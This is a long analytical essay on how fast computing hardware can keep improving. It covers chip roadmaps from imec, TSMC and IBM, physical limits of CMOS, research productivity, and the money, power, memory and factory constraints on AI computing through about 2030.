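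Energy efficiency has much less room to improve. It could keep doubling every two years into the 2060s only if reversible computing became practical, and another technology would probably have to replace CMOS by the mid-2040s. Slower progress would postpone both dates. At 2.7 years per doubling, chipmakers would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit in 21 to 23 years. Improvements in manufacturing alone may be slower still. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's prototype of June 2026 is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor, or a doubling every six and a half years at best.

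### Whether limits predict when progress stops

Markov's review gives reasons to doubt that physical limits can predict when progress will end. The more fundamental limits are too distant to affect practical computers. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would need 250 years to close a gap of 40 orders of magnitude (Markov reports this as 150 years), and another physicist's bound allowed 600 years. In 2014, industry experts expected Moore's law to last only another 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons. Koomey has since found that growth in transistor counts has slowed, which fits the experts' estimate much better than the physicists' calculations.

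Nearer limits often rest on assumptions that engineers can avoid. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the Abbe diffraction limit gives the smallest spot a lens can form with light of a given wavelength. For the 193-nanometre lasers in use, that is about 69 nanometres, which should have ruled out 65-nanometre features. Yet chipmakers used the same lasers to make the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips, and later the 14-nanometre one. Engineers distorted the masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and they built up finer patterns from several exposures. The diffraction limit still held, but it did not restrict the finished pattern as people had assumed. Current leakage, which was expected to dominate chip power, is a similar case.

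Miniaturisation continued past an apparent limit, but forecasters were too optimistic about clock speeds. The industry's roadmap once predicted processors running at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation. They ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster ones would have produced too much heat, a limit the forecasters had underestimated.

One limit that Markov considers reasonably tight comes from the speed of communication. In t steps, a signal moving at a fixed speed can travel a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, the area within that distance holds a number of processors proportional to t², and each can perform up to t operations. The total work is therefore at most proportional to t³, or t⁴ in a three-dimensional machine. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of a trillion operations would need at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in three dimensions, however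 many processors it used. This limits how much extra processors can speed up a single calculation, but not how much computing power the world can install.

Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS is more useful for forecasting than most limits because they state their assumptions and uncertainty. They leave out reversible circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory. If none of these becomes practical, efficiency will probably stop improving within a few decades. If one does, the estimate will still be correct for the technology it covers but will no longer limit computing as a whole.

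## What engineers plan to build

Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind could become a few hundred times more energy-efficient before they reach their limit. Chipmakers' published plans cover only the next 10 to 15 years. In those plans, the number of transistors in a given area doubles about every seven years rather than every two. The speed of a whole processor package grows much faster, because manufacturers plan to join more pieces of silicon in each package.

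### A doubling every seven years

The most detailed public plan comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chipmaking methods with companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. The plan's 2026 version runs from today's N2 generation to A2 in 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). These names are marketing labels, and nothing on the chips has the dimensions they suggest, which are 2 nanometres for N2 and 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) for A2.

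Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical function. A cell's width depends mainly on the spacing between neighbouring gates, the terminals that switch transistors on and off. Gate spacing multiplied by cell height is a good guide to how tightly circuits fit together. The table calculates this product from the dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* and uses the earlier year where imec gives a range.

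| Generation | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A10 | 2030 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 | 4 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 | 11 |
| A5 | 2035 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 | 23 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 | 64 |

The gates get no closer together from A10 to A5, so all the improvement has to come from shorter cells. Kressel's OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law* cites industry sources who expected even slower progress, with density taking ten years to double.

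TSMC's own figures cover fewer years but include speed and power. This table draws on *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Change of process | Volume production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic or chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | +8–10% | −15–20% | +7–10% |
| N2P to N2U | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% |
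| N2 to A14 | 2028 | +10–15% | −25–30% | +20–23% |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | not given | not given | +6% |

A customer who moves a circuit from N2 to A14 can run it 10% to 15% faster or use 25% to 30% less power, but can't get both gains in full. N2 entered volume production in late 2025, so the move takes about three years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 2.8 in that time. The power saving allows 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule, a rate that doubles efficiency every six to seven years. Nvidia's fastest GPUs have doubled their low-precision efficiency every 1.57 years. If they are to keep that pace, most of their future gains would have to come from something other than finer manufacturing.

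### New transistors and wiring

A transistor's gate controls the current flowing through a channel of silicon. In flat transistors the gate touched only the top of the channel. In FinFETs the channel is a raised fin, and the gate covers three sides of it. Gate-all-around transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate more control over the current, so less leaks when the transistor is off. The sheets may be only 5 nanometres thick, about 15 atoms, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). Intel, Samsung and TSMC all use gate-all-around transistors in their newest processes, and imec expects the design to last for several more generations.

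The next step is to stack transistors. Logic circuits need two complementary types, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. That ought to halve the area, but wires still have to reach both transistors. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%.

A CFET is hard to make because some manufacturing steps need temperatures around 1,000°C, which can ruin a finished layer underneath. Engineers can build both layers on one wafer and look for lower-temperature steps, or build the layers on separate wafers and bond them. Bonding lets engineers tune each type of transistor separately, but a slight misalignment spoils the connection.

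A third change, called backside power delivery, moves the power supply to the back of the chip. In a conventional chip, electricity enters at the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. It loses some energy on the way, and the power wiring takes up space that signal wires could use. TSMC's A16 is essentially N2P with backside power delivery added, so the first row of the table shows roughly the one-time gain from this change: up to 10% more speed and 10% more density.

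### Larger packages and closer memory

Chipmakers plan to increase the size of packages much faster than the density of chips. They measure package area in reticles. One reticle is the largest area they can print in a single exposure. TSMC (2026) now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 for 2028, with room for about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it expects to offer a 40-reticle system that occupies much of a wafer. Package area would then have grown about sevenfold in three years, while density would have improved by perhaps a quarter.

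Intel has been working towards putting a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, according to I-Connect007. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. Ten such pieces in one package would reach Intel's target without stacked transistors or a newer manufacturing process.

Nvidia's plans depend heavily on packaging. In March 2025 the company announced Rubin for 2026, with two large pieces of silicon and 50 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic, and Rubin Ultra for 2027, with four pieces and 100 petaflop/s. Another generation, Feynman, would follow in 2028. Nvidia's B300 reaches about 15 petaflop/s, so the speed of one GPU would rise almost sevenfold in two years. But Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed by using twice as much silicon, and Rubin's 50 petaflop/s applies only to inference, while Nvidia rates it at 35 for training.

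As with Blackwell, joining more silicon in one package does much less for speed per dollar, but it shortens the distance that data travels, which helps programs that wait on memory. Chips in a package sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries signals between them. Imec plans to put fast memory in the interposer itself and raise its bandwidth per square millimetre 200-fold between 2028 and 2041. That is a doubling about every 1.7 years, which is faster than Moore's law. But the bandwidth would start very low, and a larger memory in the interposer would not speed up a program that already keeps its arithmetic units busy.

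Engineers also plan to stack whole chips. TSMC expects to join one A14 chip directly to another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as its stacked N2 chips. Heat is the main obstacle, so imec's plan includes better cooling as well as better transistors.

### How close the 2026 demonstrations are to production

In June 2026 IBM (2026) announced "nanostack", a variety of CFET, and said it would fit nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than its 2 nm chip of 2021. So far its engineers have demonstrated only a reliable way to bond the layers, separately tuned channels, and a working inverter, a logic gate that swaps 0 and 1.

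IBM builds the p-type transistors first, bonds a thin layer of fresh silicon on top and then builds the n-type transistors in it. The two layers have different crystal orientations because each type of transistor conducts better in a different one. IBM also offsets the upper transistors from the lower ones so that wires can reach both layers directly. With conventional processing, heat from making the upper layer raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased leakage a hundredfold. IBM's modified process avoided most of this damage.

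The headline density of IBM's nanostack design works out at 667 million transistors per square millimetre. More Than Moore recalculated it with a standard formula based on typical circuits and got between 382 and 548 million. TSMC's N2 has 236 million by the same kind of count, so nanostack would be 1.6 to 2.3 times as dense. IBM thinks production could start in five years at the earliest. For comparison, the Japanese company Rapidus, which licensed IBM's 2021 design, plans to increase production during 2027, six years after the design was announced. No commercial process has yet reached the density that IBM reported for the 2021 design.

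The University of Illinois demonstration is further from production. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) describes how researchers stacked three layers of single-crystal silicon, the kind of material used in ordinary chips. They did the hot chemical steps before stacking, then applied each layer as a thin, flexible membrane at less than 200°C. The stack included working logic circuits and a memory cell spread over all three layers. The transistors need higher voltages than normal, which is a serious drawback because a 40% higher voltage would double the energy per switch. The researchers are confident that the process can scale up, but they have no production date.

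Atom-thin materials could eventually replace silicon in the transistor's channel. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML made transistors this way with standard factory tools, and 94% of them worked. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, a 6% failure rate would leave six billion broken. According to TrendForce, TSMC's stacked-transistor test circuit had only about 1,000 transistors.

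### How far to trust a roadmap

An industry roadmap is partly a forecast and partly a list of work to be done. Equipment makers need to know years ahead which tools their customers will want, and a shared schedule helps them aim for the same date. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, has a chapter on conventional chips that looks 15 years ahead. It sets out the "physical, electrical, and reliability requirements" for continued improvement in power, performance, area and cost. Engineers may not yet know how to meet a requirement listed for 2035.

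Roadmaps also attract customers, funding and press coverage. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* first describes the new chip's features as 0.7 nanometres wide, but later acknowledges that the number is a name for a manufacturing generation. It also estimates that an AI accelerator made with this technology could be six times as fast as today's popular ones. Twice as many transistors, each 50% faster, would make the chip three times as fast as IBM's 2 nm design. The rest of the sixfold gain presumably comes from comparing the new chip with accelerators made on older processes.

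Past roadmaps have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. The 2015 international roadmap concluded that by 2021 shrinking transistors would no longer be economical and manufacturers would stack them instead, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). Shrinking continued, and stacked logic transistors are still not on sale. Around 2020, imec's *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape* forecast that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. TSMC's densest logic went from 138 million transistors per square millimetre in its 2020 process to 236 million in N2, a 1.7-fold rise in five years, compared with the 5.7-fold rise needed to keep up with Moore's law.

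Imec has also pushed back its later dates. An earlier plan had A7 arriving around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, and the 2026 plan has it in 2033. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* showed a gate spacing of 36 to 40 nanometres for A7, but the planned spacing is now 42. In mid-2026 imec named CFETs as the leading candidate for A7. By November its chief executive expected them to reach the market only in 2036, with the A5 generation, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Since most of these revisions were delays, the estimate that density will double every seven years is more likely to be too fast than too slow. If A3 came three years late, density would double about every nine years.

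Plans for the next few years deserve more confidence than later ones. TSMC's chief executive says that a new generation takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). The processes due by 2029 must therefore be well advanced, while most of what imec shows after 2033 is still research. Even so, TSMC now lists A16 for 2027 instead of 2026, though it says the process was ready on time and that production volume depends on customers.

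A roadmap can also be right about density but wrong about how engineers will achieve it. Imec expects A14 to use High-NA machines, a new generation of printing machines that can draw finer lines. TSMC doesn't plan to use them through 2029, yet its A14 is due to improve density by almost exactly as much as imec's.

### A 2022 projection for GPUs

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to forecast how fast GPUs will get before transistors stop shrinking. One part of their model estimates a GPU's speed from its features, and the other projects how those features will change until transistors reach a minimum size. They fitted both parts to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress. Smaller transistors leave room for more cores, so core counts level off when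 transistors stop shrinking.

In one projection, transistors can shrink to roughly the size of a single silicon atom but no smaller. Growth would then stop between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs reaching 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

Chips soon passed the bottom of that range. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 by joining eight computing chips in one package. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 reaches only about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ on its ordinary cores, because Nvidia used the space for tensor cores. Its tensor cores exceed 10¹⁵, above the top of the range, in the less precise TF32 format. Packaging and specialisation, which a model of transistor size and core count largely leaves out, have therefore already brought chips past the projected ceiling or close to it, depending on whether TF32 arithmetic counts.

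No chip released so far can be used to test the predicted stopping date. The date fits imec's expectation that gate spacing will stall around 2030, but the match may be partly luck, because GPU databases usually record a process's name as its transistor size, and the sizes in the names shrink faster than the transistors do. Imec's process names reach about 0.2 nanometres, the width of a silicon atom, in 2041, when gates will probably still be almost 40 nanometres apart.

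### Light, superconductors and qubits

Optical computers are especially suited to multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of numbers. Beams of light encode the list, optical components encode the grid, and the beams combine to give the answer in a single pass. Neural networks do this multiplication constantly, so AI inference is the natural use. But the machine has to convert numbers from electronic signals to light and back, and small errors in the beams limit precision. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a processor, built at the company Lightmatter, that ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100.

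Light is much closer to everyday use for carrying data than for calculating. TSMC planned to start producing an optical connection inside the chip package in 2026. It says the connection is twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module on the circuit board and has a tenth of the delay. This would help large AI systems, whose chips exchange data constantly, but not a program that fits on one chip.

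Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch very quickly with little energy. They need refrigeration to a few degrees above absolute zero, which is practical only for large machines that run all the time. They also lack dense memory, so they would suit long calculations on data that can stay inside the refrigerator. They might be used for large simulations and some AI work if engineers solve the memory problem, but not for phones or ordinary servers.

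Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. They are faster than ordinary computers only where an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. The known speedups are very large for factoring large numbers, which would break common encryption, and probably for simulating some molecules and materials. The speedup is much smaller for searching an unstructured list of N possibilities, where the number of steps falls from about N to about √N.

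A quantum computer can search a set of possibilities in roughly the square root of the number of steps a classical computer needs, but slow hardware can easily cancel that gain. Suppose a GPU checks a trillion possibilities per second and an error-corrected quantum computer completes 100 search steps per second. Both would take more than three years to search 10²⁰ possibilities. Quantum computers also offer no known general advantage for word processing, web servers or the arithmetic of today's AI models, so it would make little sense to add their speed to a forecast of FLOP/s.

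### Faster software on the same chips

Charles Leiserson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that computing could keep improving after transistors stop shrinking. They expected gains from more efficient software, better algorithms, and simpler or more specialised hardware. To show how much speed ordinary programming wastes, they multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a computer with 18 cores.

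| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C, using all cores | 70 | 366 |
| Plus splitting the grids into blocks | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Plus automatic vector instructions | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Plus hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.41 | 62,806 |

Every version of the program does the same 137 billion multiplications and additions. Python spends extra time interpreting each instruction as it runs, while a C program is translated into machine code beforehand. Splitting the grids into blocks keeps numbers in the small, fast memory close to each core, and vector instructions process several numbers at once. Together the changes cut the time from seven hours to less than half a second. If computing speed doubled every two years, the same improvement would take 32 years.

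Programmers can get that speed-up only once, because the last version already ran at about 40% of the machine's peak speed and further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. AI companies have used carefully tuned matrix multiplication for years, and Python programmers can get most of the gain by calling a standard library. The waste is greater in the many programs that nobody has had a reason to optimise, but each of them would have to be optimised separately.

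Better algorithms can speed up a program beyond what the machine's peak rate would otherwise allow, because they remove operations. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two grids, each divided into four blocks, can be multiplied with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method through twelve levels of division in a 4,096-wide grid would leave about a fifth of the multiplications, although extra additions cancel some of the benefit. The saving grows with the size of the problem. Nobody can schedule such discoveries, however, and Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the steady improvement that smaller transistors once gave to almost every program.

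## What money, power and factories allow

Engineers can build the chips on their roadmaps only if companies keep paying for research, factories and data centers. The cost of all three has been rising, and economists have measured the increase most carefully for research.

### More research for each doubling

Bloom and three other economists measured how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. As Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set it out, growth is a product of two things:

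**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

Doubling every two years equals continuous growth of 35% a year, and they assumed that chips kept up this rate from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of American men with a degree. "Researchers" therefore means the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold. Since growth didn't speed up, each researcher's contribution must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

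The factor depends on which research spending is included. Using patents to exclude research unrelated to Moore's law gives a factor between 8 and 26. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

If research budgets stopped growing, chips would still improve. Suppose productivity falls because each doubling is harder than the last, and not simply because time passes. With constant effort, the growth rate after t years would then be

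**35% / (1 + 0.068t)**

With flat budgets, the doubling time would rise from two years to four after 15 years, so density would grow more and more slowly but without a limit. Imec already plans for much slower growth, with density doubling every seven years, or rising about 10% a year. Under the formula, growth would slow to that rate only after 37 years of flat budgets. Either research has been getting harder more quickly than it did before 2014, or something other than research now limits density.

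Factories have also become more expensive. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 2020, TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on its first factory in Arizona, and by 2024 it planned to spend over $65 billion on three. A more expensive factory doesn't have to make chips more expensive if it produces more of them or better ones, but its owner has to sell enough to recover the money. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced logic chips in volume.

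### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending on AI chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year, which accounts for more than half of the growth in new capacity. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, because buyers' money comes from an economy that grows far more slowly.

By Epoch AI's estimate, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of US GDP before the AI boom to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If it grows 1.7-fold a year while the economy grows 5% a year in money terms, its share reaches 10% when

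**1.4% × (1.7/1.05)^t = 10%**

which gives t = 4.1 years, or early 2030. The calculation assumes that all American spending on computing grows as fast as world spending on AI chips has, that the US keeps its share of that spending, and that GDP growth doesn't change. The 1.7-fold figure excludes inflation and the 5% includes it, but treating both alike would move the date by only a few months.

The 10% limit is also an assumption. No law forbids a country from spending more, but 10% of GDP is over half of what American businesses and households now invest in everything, including housing. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

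| Assumption changed | Years until spending reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Only AI spending grows faster than the economy | 5.1 |
| Starting share is 2% | 3.3 |
| Spending grows 1.5-fold a year | 5.5 |
| The economy grows 10% a year | 4.5 |
| The limit is 30% of GDP | 6.4 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which put AI spending at about 0.8% of GDP. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI counts all spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending.

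The 2% starting figure reflects broader measures of the boom. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculated that first-quarter capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, about $150 billion, equaled 2% of US output that quarter, though the companies spend some of that money abroad. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including just under $600 billion in the United States, which is also close to 2% of US GDP.

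Tripling the limit on spending would allow only 2.3 more years of growth, and at 1.7-fold annual growth, spending would equal US GDP in under nine years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit leaves room for chips' energy efficiency to keep doubling every two years for another 15 to 17 years, so spending will almost certainly level off before chip efficiency does.

After that, the capacity sold each year can grow only slightly faster than price-performance. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, growth in capacity sold would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about 20. If price-performance returned to its longer-run improvement of about 30% a year, capacity sold would double only about every two and a half years. Growth in installed capacity would slow later. It would still be about 1.9-fold in the first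 year after growth in capacity sold fell to 1.5-fold, and 1.7-fold in the second.

### Who pays for the data centers

The largest buyers' capital spending may exceed the cash from their operations well before spending reaches 10% of GDP. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the same five companies had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash had grown 23% a year. If both trends continue, spending will overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon was close to that point earlier. Its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March, according to The Next Web (2026).

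A company whose spending exceeds its cash flow can borrow, sell shares or lease, and FactSet (2026) reports that the five are increasingly doing all three. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and Amazon sold bonds. All five remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life.

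AI developers with little cash have also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds computing for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying.

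Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deal is good evidence of this for the next year or two, but weaker evidence for 2030, because it depends on a few suppliers' willingness to take on risk. Each further guarantee exposes Broadcom or Google to the same risk, a fall in demand for AI. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, and cites estimates that meeting demand in 2030 could take about $7 trillion.

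Analysts expect large cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027, but their forecast deserves little weight because their consensus for 2026 rose by half between January and July, from roughly $485 billion to $730 billion in the figures that The Next Web quotes. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If that happened, the computing capacity added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance from 2028.

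### Longer waits for larger projects

Even investors with enough money may have to wait for what they buy. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer waits at each scale of investment.

| Main task | Investment | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
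| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The wait grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

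The five-year delay depends on how investors behave. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold steps, which would add only about two years if each wait counted once. The waits add up to more because investors, unsure of AI's returns, want to see how one expansion pays off before funding the next, and larger projects take longer to show results. If investors commit early, much of the delay disappears. The estimate of a year per tenfold step is also rough, since the same essay elsewhere gives eight months and describes four months as plausible.

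Construction in 2025 and 2026 does not show waits getting longer. The essay listed Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now lists it as reaching 1.6 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that builders at the sites it covers needed between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to 1 GW, including the builders' own projections for unfinished sites.

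Delays have been common but short. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to each pass 1 GW, including cooling, between January and July 2026. A year later, Amazon's New Carlisle site and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene had reached about 1 GW, and the other two sites were no larger than Abilene. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned, slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

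AI developers' spending on computing has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both above the 2.2-fold trend that longer waits were supposed to slow. These companies can still take over capacity that others would have used, so their faster growth doesn't refute the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their share were 20% and their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories and power plants allowed.

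### Power, chips, data and latency through 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates how large a training run the physical supply of each input would permit by 2030. The table shows the range for each input. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
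| Power across a US network | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits a training run because each step must finish before the next begins. More chips can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model only slightly. The researchers concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, enough to continue the fourfold yearly growth in training compute. They expected power to run short first and chips second.

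A run of that size would be 5,000 times as large as the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, which drew 27 megawatts. The researchers expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, lower precision by two and longer runs by three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times the power used for Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Two years later, the estimate for one campus looks about right. Epoch AI put the largest site at about 1 GW in November 2026, not counting cooling, and the largest planned one at 2.3 GW in 2028. A 6 GW run would therefore need several sites.

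The total power needed for AI has grown much faster than the 2024 analysis assumed. It projected that AI data centers in North America would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies roughly 8 GW by mid-2026. By then, according to Epoch AI, the world's AI hardware needed about as much power as New York State. The state's peak demand is around 31 GW. If the United States has 72% of that hardware, the same as its share of chip purchases, it already needs about 22 GW for AI. The comparison is imperfect because the newer figure includes chips that owners have not yet switched on, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

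Chip supply is also on course. The stock would reach about 450 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 even if sales growth slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year after 2027. The analysis's central case of 100 million for one training run would use less than a quarter of that stock. Construction records can't be used to test the estimates for data and latency, because those estimates concern how AI training works.

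Power could still become a hard limit soon after 2030. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves 1.4-fold, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 22 GW, demand would take a little over five years to reach 477 GW, the average output of all American power stations in 2023. Data centers draw perhaps half their rated power, which would delay that by about a year.

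New power plants take years to build but are not especially expensive. According to the 2024 analysis, power stations and their equipment would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs they supply, and builders could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of a decision. A grid connection is often harder to get than the power itself. Anthropic's partners spread its new capacity over five sites, partly because different developers already held permits and large grid connections. In Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to stop Amazon from drawing more than 300 of its contracted 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

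Many announced data centers will never use the power requested for them. In Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), analysts expect developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, which leaves a quarter of the requested power. But requests doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a steady quarter of them would still mean rapid growth.

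A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, judged that investment, hardware and energy would probably continue to grow exponentially to 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats three courses as plausible up to 2030: AI progress could slow or plateau because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. These courses describe progress in what AI can do, which could slow or speed up even if growth in computing power did not change.

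### Memory runs short before logic

Since 2025, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has held back AI chip production more than any other shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became scarce as new chips used more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The three main memory producers have sold nearly all they can make, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

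The memory shortage affects how much computing each dollar buys, as well as the volume produced. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory accounted for $20 billion of the about $30 billion rise in component spending in 2025. Part of the increase bought more memory per chip, but where producers charge more for the same memory, each dollar buys less computing. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes memory as a binding constraint, and notes that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes the memory used in AI chips.

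Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. AI companies therefore have few other buyers left to outbid, and their supply of both can now grow only as fast as producers expand. But the four companies used just 12% of advanced logic, and AI companies can get more of it by outbidding the phone and PC makers that use most of the rest.

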